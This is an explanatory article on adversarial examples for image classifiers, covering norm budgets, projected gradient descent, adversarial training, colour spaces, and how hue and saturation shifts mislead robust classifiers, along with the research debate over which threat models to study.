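# Colour changes that preserve image content but mislead adversarially robust classifiers

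## Background: adversarial examples, adversarial training and digital colour

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "lion" or "garbage truck". Since the late 2010s, researchers have known how to train "adversarially robust" classifiers, which often keep the right label even when an attacker slightly alters the pixels in the most damaging way available. Many of these classifiers lose accuracy when someone recolours an image, even though people still recognise everything in it. "Robust" here refers to one precisely defined kind of change, and most recolourings fall outside it.

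### Images, labels and adversarial examples

A digital colour image is a long list of numbers. Each pixel holds three of them, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. An image of 224 × 224 pixels is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, writes the classifier as a function f that turns such a list x into one score per class. The label is the class k with the highest score:

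$$F(x) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

The function contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights, written θ. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores for image x fit the correct label y. Ordinary training, which produces a standard classifier, adjusts θ to lower the average loss over many labelled images.

Most experiments use one of two image collections, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers generally report accuracy on a separate set of 50,000 validation images.

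An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, credit the discovery to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who published it in 2013. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested a one-step attack on their standard network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly without the attack and 6.4% with it. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. The attacker then changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss.

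The MNIST attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see. Attacks on photographs need much smaller changes. Wang and colleagues tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, against an attack that could change each colour value by at most 4/255, or about 0.016. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to zero.

### Norms and budgets

To make "slightly" precise, researchers write the altered image as x + δ and measure the size of the perturbation δ with a norm. Two norms dominate:

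$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The attacker may choose any δ whose norm does not exceed a budget ε, so the permitted images form a ball of radius ε around x (a cube under ℓ∞). The threat model consists of the norm, the budget and an assumption about what the attacker knows. Most of the figures below assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the classifier completely.

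On CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. On ImageNet the standard ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, though some studies go up to 8/255. A common ℓ2 budget on ImageNet is 3, which Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) used in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*.

In the 0-to-255 units of an image file, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every red, green and blue value change by up to 8 steps at once. An ℓ2 budget of 3 on a 224 × 224 image allows about 2 steps per value if the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values. The same budget also allows an attacker to turn three pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. The CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 values per image, allows a little over 2 steps each.

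Researchers chose norms as convenient stand-ins for what a person would notice. Mądry and colleagues named richer measures of visual similarity as an important direction for future work. A content-preserving change, after which a person still sees the same content, can be many times larger than any of these budgets.

### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst image the attacker could make from it. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

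$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation within budget that most increases the loss on one labelled image (x, y). The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that make this worst loss small on average over the data distribution 𝒟. If the true inner maximum is low for an image, no perturbation in the ball raises the loss much, whatever method an attacker uses to search for one. The objective places no condition on images outside the ball.

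Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Start at a random point inside the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and take a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Under ℓ∞ this means moving every value by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under ℓ2 it means moving along the gradient itself, scaled to length α.
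3. If the step has left the ball, project back to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞ this clips each value to within ε of the original; under ℓ2 it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε. Clip the result to the valid range of pixel values as well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In the ℓ∞ case, steps 2 and 3 fit in one line, where Π stands for the projection:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\right)$$

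*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (Carletti, Terzi and Susto, 2022) gives the rule for any ℓp norm. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) still uses the ℓ∞ version that Mądry and colleagues set out nine years earlier.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a 7-step attack during training, with a step size of 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. After each attack, they updated the weights using the altered images and their correct labels, then repeated the process with the next batch. Their wide network reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered test images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. The same design trained on unaltered images reached 95.2% on unaltered test images.

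There is decent evidence that PGD comes close to finding the worst-case perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their experiment cannot rule out a rare perturbation that PGD misses, so accuracy under any attack is an upper limit on accuracy in the true worst case. Stronger attacks do lower the measured accuracy. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-101, a widely used network design, scored 46.5% under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune, has become the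 usual test.

From here on, "robust classifier" means a classifier trained in this way against norm-bounded perturbations. Such a classifier need not be robust to other changes or have human-like vision. Reznik and colleagues generated ambiguous images designed to make robust classifiers disagree, then asked people to choose between two labels for each image. Seventeen robust classifiers not used to make the images matched individual participants 67.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants matched one another 81.3% of the time.

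### The cost in clean accuracy, and the current record

Robust classifiers usually do worse than standard ones on unaltered images. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-101, on the full ImageNet validation set. The standard version had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) of 76.13%. The robust version had 57.90%, which is about 9,100 more mistakes on the 50,000 images. Under a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 3, the robust version did better, with 36.11% accuracy compared with 0.35% for the standard version.

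A gap this wide complicates later comparisons, since a robust classifier may score lower on recoloured images only because it was already less accurate on the originals. Chen and colleagues therefore ran their distortion tests only on the 27,343 images that both versions of ResNet-50 had labelled correctly before distortion.

Newer robust models lose less accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 30 robust ImageNet models with standard models of the same architecture and found an average loss of 8.5 points. One robust model was 0.39 points more accurate than its counterpart. Whether some loss is unavoidable remains an open question. According to Carletti and colleagues, researchers first thought that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict, but a later analysis showed that the classes in common image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to achieve both in principle.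 On that view, the loss comes from current networks and training methods.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its best entries, as Bunzel listed them in July 2026, were these:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

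All three use MeanSparse, a 2024 technique that modifies a network after adversarial training. The leaderboard had no model newer than 2024, and it has no ℓ2 track for ImageNet. It also excludes defences that add randomness when classifying an image because, as Huang and colleagues explain, attackers who adapt to these defences often break them.

*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, achieved with a larger network and more computer-generated training images. If the budget was the usual 4/255, that is more than nine points above the leaderboard's best. Wang and colleagues got 60.0% at 4/255 from a CLIP-style model that had never trained on ImageNet's labels. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues reported 72.03% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on ImageNet. Their method raised both clean and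 robust accuracy, though these results are not records.

The highest achievable robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier work in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90% as models and datasets grew, partly because some of the attacked images also fool people.

### How computers describe colour

Red, green and blue (RGB) values suit screens and cameras. A burnt-orange pixel, for example, might have red 200, green 100 and blue 50. These values do not separate how bright a colour is from which colour it is. Other colour spaces represent the same information differently.

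HSV describes a pixel with red 200, green 100 and blue 50 by its hue, saturation and value. Value is the largest of the three numbers, here 200, or 0.78 after division by 255. Saturation is the gap between the largest and smallest numbers, divided by the largest, which here is (200 − 50) / 200 = 0.75. A grey pixel, whose three numbers are equal, has saturation 0. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. When red is the largest number, the hue is 60° × (green − blue) / (largest − smallest). For this pixel, that gives 60° × 50 / 150 = 20°, a little way from red towards yellow.

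A hue rotation moves the hue of every pixel by the same angle. Rotating the orange pixel by 120° turns it green, with red 50, green 200 and blue 100. Saturation and value do not change.

However, the green pixel looks lighter. Human vision is much more sensitive to green light than to blue. Luma is a weighted brightness that, unlike HSV, accounts for this difference. Its most common version is 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. The orange pixel has a luma of 59.8 + 58.7 + 5.7, or about 124, and the green one about 144. Pure yellow and pure blue share the highest possible value in HSV, but their lumas are about 226 and 29.

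The International Commission on Illumination introduced the Lab and CIELUV colour spaces in 1976 so that equal distances between colours would correspond roughly to equal perceived differences. Each has a lightness axis L\* from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and two axes for colour. In Lab, a\* runs from green to red and b\* from blue to yellow.

Converting the orange pixel to CIELAB starts with undoing the non-linear coding of the image file, which gives 0.578, 0.127 and 0.032 for the physical amounts of red, green and blue light. Their weighted sum, 0.2126 × 0.578 + 0.7152 × 0.127 + 0.0722 × 0.032, is the luminance Y, about 0.216. For all but very dark colours, L\* is 116 times the cube root of Y, minus 16. The cube root of 0.216 is 0.6, so L\* is 53.6. Similar formulas give a\* = 36.3 and b\* = 45.4. CIELUV has the same L\* but different colour axes, where the pixel has u\* = 80.1 and v\* =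 39.9. The green pixel has an L\* of 71.5, so the hue rotation raised L\* by about 18 without changing the HSV value.

Colour is one of several cues in an image that a classifier can use to label it. A shape cue is the outline of an object, such as the pointed ears and arched back of a cat. A texture cue is the fine pattern of a surface, such as fur or wrinkled elephant skin, which is visible even in a small patch. A colour cue is the hue, saturation or brightness typical of a class, such as the blue around a ship at sea. Carletti and colleagues isolated the colour cue by painting every pixel of an image in the image's average colour, so that a classifier could get the label right only from that colour.

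## Content-preserving changes compared with norm-bounded perturbations

If a red car in a photograph is recoloured green, people still see a car. The change can move a pixel value by 100 or more on the 0-to-255 scale, while the usual ℓ∞ budgets allow 4 or 8. Norm-bounded robustness does not cover such changes, and researchers have disagreed since at least 2018 about whether they belong in the threat model.

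### Five kinds of attacker input

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) groups attackers by the inputs they may give a classifier. Some must start from an image they did not choose, while others can make one from scratch. They also differ in how much a human observer may notice.

| Kind of input | Attacker chooses the starting image? | What the result must satisfy | Example |
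|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | No | Nobody can detect any change | No convincing case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | No | The content stays the same | A pirated stream that evades a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Yes | It looks or sounds real to a person | A voicemail that secretly commands a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Yes | It carries a certain payload | Spam, or working malware |
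| Unconstrained input | Yes | Nothing | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Indistinguishable and content-preserving perturbations both start from a random image from the data. A perturbation is indistinguishable if a person who compares the result with the original finds no difference. It preserves content if the person still recognises the same thing, however obvious the alteration. Changing a car's colour between red and green, for example, is easy to notice but leaves the content intact. If the original shows a particular man, the result must clearly show that man, whereas a content constraint may allow a picture of any cat.

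Every indistinguishable change therefore preserves content, but many visible changes preserve it too. Gilmer and colleagues describe a continuum along which changes become more visible until they start to damage the content. They knew of no function that could locate the point where this damage starts.

The norm ball is missing from the table because it matches none of the five kinds. It comes closest to the indistinguishable perturbation, since a small enough ball contains only images that look the same as the original. But it leaves out many changes that are just as hard to see, such as shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel, which is usually a large change in any ℓp norm.

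### A formal condition for preserving content

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, wrote content preservation as a condition on two labels. Let Ω stand for human vision and F for the classifier. Given an image x, the attacker looks for an image x\* such that

$$\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x) \quad \text{and} \quad F(x^*) \neq F(x)$$

The human label stays the same and the classifier's label changes. No norm appears, so x\* may be any distance from x.

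Read literally, the condition treats a recolouring that corrects a classifier's mistake as an attack, because it compares the classifier's new label with its old one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by starting only from images that the classifier labels correctly. They also replace Ω with a "labelling oracle", which gives every possible image its true label or, if people could not label it, puts it in a "garbage class".

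Nobody can compute Ω, so Hosseini and Poovendran put a rule in its place. They shift the hue of every pixel by one amount δ_H and the saturation of every pixel by another amount δ_S, and leave the HSV value alone:

$$x_H^* = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x_S^* = \mathrm{clip}(x_S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1), \qquad x_V^* = x_V$$

Hue in the colour-shifted images is measured from 0 to 1 instead of 0° to 360°. To justify the rule, the paper cites the human "shape bias", a tendency to name objects by shape more than by colour. The rule is therefore an assumption about Ω. The paper includes sample images in which the objects are easy to recognise, but reports no test in which people labelled them. The assumption is reasonable for CIFAR-10 because colour defines none of its ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck).

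### How far a colour shift moves an image

Rotating the hue of a red pixel with values (200, 50, 50) by 120° gives (50, 200, 50). Red falls by 150, green rises by 150, and blue is unchanged. The ℓ∞ distance is therefore 150/255, or about 0.59, which is about 19 times a budget of 8/255.

For the ℓ2 distance, suppose that all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 image have this colour. Then

$$\|x^* - x\|_2 = \sqrt{1024 \times 2 \times \left(\tfrac{150}{255}\right)^2} \approx 26.6$$

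The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so the rotated image lies at about 53 times the allowed distance from the original. A hue rotation of this image would stay within the ℓ∞ budget only up to about 3.2°, and within the ℓ2 budget only up to about 1.6°.

Real photographs contain duller colours, so hue rotation changes their pixel values less. The rotation leaves the largest and smallest of a pixel's three channel values unchanged, so no channel can change by more than the gap between them. A grey image does not change at all. If the gap is 8 steps or less in every pixel, every hue rotation stays inside the 8/255 ball.

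An attacker using a colour shift also chooses only two numbers, the shifts in hue and saturation, compared with 3,072 for a pixelwise attack on a CIFAR-10 image. Combining every whole degree of hue with 201 evenly spaced saturation shifts produces 72,360 versions of an image, so one can check the colour shifts almost exhaustively. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of the 3,072 values, or roughly 10^3,780 images, so PGD can only sample the ℓ∞ ball and follow gradients.

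Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, generalised this contrast. In an additive threat model, each pixel gets its own change. In a functional threat model, one function f applies to every pixel:

$$\text{additive: } (x_1 + \delta_1, \ldots, x_n + \delta_n) \qquad\qquad \text{functional: } (f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

Under the functional model, two pixels that share a colour before the attack still share one afterwards. This can preserve relations such as shading, and Laidlaw and Feizi argue that larger changes can therefore go unnoticed. They wanted the result to look unaltered, which is a narrower aim than preserving content, so they limited how far the function f could move any colour.

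They also proved that combining the two models permits images that neither permits alone. Suppose two grey pixels both have brightness 0.8, the functional model can brighten or darken everything by up to 10%, and the additive model can change each pixel by up to 0.03. Brightening both pixels by 10% gives 0.88, and additive changes of 0.03 in opposite directions then give 0.91 and 0.85. The additive model alone could not move either pixel that far, and the functional model alone could not make equal pixels unequal. A classifier that withstands each kind of change separately may therefore still fail when an attacker uses both.

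Content-preserving changes that exceed the norm bound need not involve colour. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They altered only background pixels more than two pixels away from any bright stroke, so the digit stayed legible. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the network, and needed a median of six tries to produce an error.

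### Small changes that alter the correct label

Conversely, a change inside a norm ball can alter what people see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of removing a few important edges from an image. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), closeness in an ℓp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

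Research on such changes grew out of work on classifiers that ignore too much. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that can also run backwards. Its last layer holds the class scores and a much larger set of numbers that play no part in the label. They combined the scores from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a picture. The picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. A gradient-based version of the attack had much the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152. Because these changes had no size limit, the experiment shows that a classifier can miss a change of content, but not that a small change can alter content.

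About four months later, two of the four researchers and three new co-authors added a size limit. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) looked for images inside the norm ball that people would label differently from the original. The same five researchers extended the experiment in a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues. Both papers used MNIST, the only dataset on which networks could then withstand large perturbations.

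The automated attack starts with a test digit, say an 8. It searches the training images of other digits, slightly rotated or shifted, for the one closest to that 8. It then moves the 8 towards this image as far as the norm bound allows. Tramèr and colleagues also had one of their team alter 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label different from the original.

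| Budget | Method | Share of images with a new human label |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (about 26 of 784 pixels changed in successful cases) | Automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | Automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels have changed, whatever the size of each change.

A mathematical guarantee of robustness does not prevent errors on these images. Another group had proved that its network would keep the original test label for at least 87% of MNIST test images under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images made within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof. But it agreed with the people's labels on only 63% of those images, and on only 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but the label it guaranteed was wrong for images that had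 become different digits.

Adversarial training made this problem worse. On the automatically generated images with a budget of 0.3 that had changed the human label, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while the network from Mądry and colleagues, trained at the same budget, never agreed with them. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at different budgets and found that those trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

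Such networks still score well on ordinary digits because MNIST contains few awkward cases. Its digits are centred and straightened, so a crude cue can work. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which helps to predict an 8 even though it does not define one. Noise of 0.4 does not destroy this cue.

A budget of 0.4 is 102/255, nearly 13 times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so the MNIST results do not settle what happens at the smaller budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied the 8/255 budget in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The researchers counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers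 gave the original label, or if one human did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had in effect changed the image into one of a different animal or vehicle.

The 727 images make up about 7% of the test set, and leaving them out raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%. The count is rough, because the few labellers came from the team, and it applies to attacks on one very robust network. Even so, it shows that some perturbations inside the standard norm ball change an image's label.

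Similar results hold for photographs with more pixels, though the evidence involves larger changes. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used adversarially trained networks to design perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 30, ten times the limit usually used in training. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original category. When a perturbation targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations designed with a standard network had little effect on people. Extending the viewing time to as long as 0.8 seconds made little difference.

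Recolouring can move an image much further than that. A 224 × 224 image made entirely of the red pixel from earlier moves by an ℓ2 distance of about 186 under a 120° hue rotation. Even if the largest and smallest channels differ by only 50 steps in each pixel, the distance is more than 50. But when Tramèr and colleagues replaced the hermit crab in an ImageNet photograph with a strawberry, the image moved by only 22. An ℓ2 ball wide enough to include the recoloured crab would usually also include the strawberry.

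Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "aligned" with the oracle if, for every image, all images with the same label are closer to it than any image with a different label. The crab and the strawberry show that ℓ2 distance is not aligned. With a small budget, a classifier can meet the robustness target and still fail on harmless changes outside the ball. With a large budget, it must ignore real changes of content inside the ball. They prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone with such a distance could label a new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

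### When colour is part of the content

So far the objects have kept their labels under any hue. That depends on which labels are available.

A hue rotation of 45° changes a typical pixel of a lemon from (240, 220, 60) to (125, 240, 60), a lime green. Someone sorting fruit into "citrus" and "other" would give the same answer for both images, but someone choosing between "lemon" and "lime" would probably switch. They might still recognise the lemon by its pointed end.

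ImageNet has a single class for traffic lights, whichever lamp is lit, so no hue rotation changes the label. But a driverless car must decide whether to stop, and a 120° rotation that turns a red lamp green may reverse the right answer. However, the lit lamp in a vertical signal is still at the top, where red belongs, so an attentive driver might conclude that the signal was faulty. Rotating a green lamp by 120° makes it blue, which has no meaning in a traffic signal. An oracle for this stop-or-go decision might well put both images in the garbage class.

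A colour change can preserve an image's correct label in one dataset but not in another. CIFAR-10 has a single label for birds, while ImageNet separates many species, including the indigo bunting, whose male is almost entirely blue in the breeding season. Rotating the hue by 120° makes him red, so that he looks more like a summer tanager, which is not an ImageNet class. The picture still shows a bird, but a birdwatcher would no longer call it an indigo bunting.

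Recolouring a red tomato green changes its apparent ripeness but not what kind of object it is. The correct label stays the same for a classifier that identifies produce at a supermarket checkout, but changes for one that separates ripe fruit from unripe.

What counts as content therefore depends on the task. This also follows from the definitions of Jacobsen and colleagues (2018), who call a perturbation "semantic" if it changes the oracle's label and "nuisance" if it does not. Because the oracle can only choose from a given list of classes, changing the list can turn a nuisance perturbation into a semantic one.

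Once the list of labels is fixed, researchers can still test whether content is preserved by showing people the recoloured images and counting their answers. Most frogs in photographs are green or brown, and a classifier may do well by relying on those colours. But people would still call a purple frog a frog, so a classifier that fails on it has made an error. A classifier that stops recognising an indigo bunting recoloured red has not necessarily made an error, because the bird's blue colour helps identify it. Accuracy losses on recoloured CIFAR-10 images are therefore easier to interpret than losses on ImageNet, where some apparent errors may be reasonable responses to changed content. Using small hue shifts or collecting human labels for the altered images reduces this problem.

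### Which threat model to study

Gilmer and colleagues objected to norm bounds on practical grounds. They found well over fifty papers that used essentially the same rules, in which the attacker gets a random image and may change it by up to a fixed ℓp distance. Many of these papers presented their defences as security measures. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep the changed image indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

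Their main counterexample is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid. An automated filter compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast, and the pirate must alter the video enough to get past it. The alteration can be obvious, because viewers will accept a cropped picture or a thick border as long as they can enjoy the fight. Real pirates already crop videos or film a television screen. A pirate could also shift the colours if viewers put up with it, and a filter robust only within 8/255 would not be guaranteed to catch the altered video.

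They find other common examples no more convincing. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to misread a stop sign could simply knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign, rather than alter it slightly as researchers often imagine.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier will get an ordinary image wrong. Adversarial training often makes this attack easier by lowering accuracy on unaltered images. *Ares* (2022), which presents software for simulating contests between attackers and defenders, likewise reports that the usual threat model does not motivate people who build machine-learning systems.

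Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate subsection. He wrote that ordinary test images do not represent deployment either, since attackers are sometimes present. An error that an attacker can easily find and repeat matters more than its rarity suggests. On this view, the choice of classifier depends on how often attacks happen. Using Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures for ResNet-50, the robust version is more accurate overall than the standard one only if more than about 34% of images come from an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Newer robust classifiers lose less clean accuracy, which lowers that threshold, but the calculation still assumes that the attacker stays within the norm bound.

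The stronger case for norm bounds concerns measurement and has little to do with present-day attackers. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the norm-ball test meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. If no change below a certain size should alter the label, every image in the ball has a known correct label, and no person has to check it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that robustness measures progress separately from ordinary accuracy. Classifiers that outperform people on unaltered images can do no better than chance under perturbations that would not fool even an uninformed person.

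Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, defend the toy problem of norm-bounded perturbations by comparing it with attacks on language models. These attacks often aim to produce "harmful" text, which has no formal definition. Almost any input is allowed, and human experts still find stronger attacks than automated search does. With image classifiers, researchers could state the limit on the perturbation, count the errors and compare defences. Rando and colleagues call robustness in the ℓp ball necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. It remains unsolved after a decade of work, and they see little hope for vaguer problems if researchers cannot solve precise ones.

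Much of this dispute is about the purpose of the research. Rando and colleagues accept that work on real security can address loosely defined attacks, but recommend well-defined subproblems for scientific understanding. Gilmer and colleagues suggest presenting research on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. Both groups ask researchers to state which aim they have.

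Researchers still disagree about whether progress on the toy problem carries over to other changes. Gilmer and colleagues thought in 2018 that it did not, because the best defences optimised the norm-ball score directly. Researchers also disagree about whether robustness in the ball is necessary. The MNIST experiments show that it is not when the ball contains images with a different correct label, since a perfect classifier would then have to change its answer. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' count suggests that it is necessary for all but a minority of test images. Jacobsen and colleagues took a similar middle position in 2019, considering norm-bounded robustness a useful benchmark but not a full account of errors even inside the ball.

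Some researchers have tried to keep a precise limit on image changes while measuring their size in a way closer to human perception. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limits the attacker by LPIPS, a distance that compares how a neural network responds to two images, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. LPIPS matches perception better than simple norms do, but it relies on a neural network, and Gilmer and colleagues had already pointed out the difficulty of using such networks to measure the robustness of similar ones.

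One short-term proposal is to choose families of changes that people agree preserve content, and to keep some of those families out of training for use as tests. Colour shifts suit this well because two numbers specify each shift exactly, so different laboratories can run the same test, and because most shifts lie far outside the usual norm balls. Researchers still need to check that people would give the changed image the same label, especially where colour helps to define the class.

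## What a colour change does to the shapes in an image

A hue rotation leaves the boundaries in an image where they were, but it can change the brightness contrast that helps people and networks find them. Some saturation shifts delete boundaries altogether. Researchers who test classifiers with colour shifts usually assume that recolouring leaves shape alone. Hosseini and Poovendran based their rule on this assumption, treating the HSV value channel as the carrier of an object's structure and hue and saturation as separate from it.

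### Boundaries under a colour map

A shape feature is information about where the boundaries in an image run, how they bend and where they meet. It covers the outlines of whole objects and of their parts, such as the wheels of a truck. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines shape by spatial arrangement and contours. Changing a stop sign from red to green or grey leaves its octagonal outline intact.

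Write x_p for the colour of pixel p. The boundaries of an image x are then the pairs of neighbouring pixels with different colours:

$$B(x) = \{(p,q) : p \text{ and } q \text{ are neighbours and } x_p \neq x_q\}$$

A colour map f replaces each colour with another by the same rule at every pixel. The rule takes no account of position, so it cannot move a boundary. Neighbours that share a colour before the change also share one afterwards, so the rule cannot create a boundary either. It can only delete one, by turning two different colours into the same colour. A one-to-one map never does that, because it sends different colours to different colours:

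$$B(f(x)) \subseteq B(x), \quad \text{with equality for every } x \text{ if } f \text{ is one-to-one}$$

Hue rotation keeps different colours different, because rotating back by the same angle restores the original image. A 120° rotation only moves each pixel's red value to the green channel, its green value to blue and its blue value to red.

The functional attacks of Laidlaw and Feizi can map two different colours to the same colour. They limit how far each colour may move, but that limit alone would still allow two colours to merge if they start no more than twice the limit apart. The attacks also penalise functions that move similar colours in different directions, which makes such mergers less likely.

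Even a map that keeps every boundary can make an image hard to recognise. The set B(x) includes boundaries between greys one step apart as well as those between black and white. Reducing contrast is one-to-one in exact arithmetic, yet people's accuracy in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) fell to chance when images kept 1% of their contrast. Rounding to whole numbers makes this worse because it leaves only about four shades. A photographic negative, which subtracts each channel value from 255, is one-to-one even after rounding, but Hosseini and Poovendran note that people find negatives harder to recognise than colour-shifted images.

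### Hue rotation and brightness contrast

A network has to detect the boundaries from pixel values. In a convolutional network, a common design for image classifiers, each unit in the first layer multiplies the red, green and blue values in a small patch by learned weights and adds up the results. A simple edge-detecting unit subtracts the values on one side of the patch from those on the other.

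Take a red object with pixel values (200, 50, 50) on a grey background of (138, 138, 138). Across its outline, red rises by 62 while green and blue each fall by 88. After a 120° hue rotation the object is (50, 200, 50), so green rises by 62 while red and blue fall by 88. The outline has not moved, but what an edge detector computes there depends on its weights:

| Weights on red, green and blue | Edge signal before | Edge signal after |
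|---|---|---|
| Luma (0.299, 0.587, 0.114) | −43 | 0 |
| Plain average (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | −38 | −38 |
| Red only (1, 0, 0) | 62 | −88 |
| Red minus green (1, −1, 0) | 150 | −150 |

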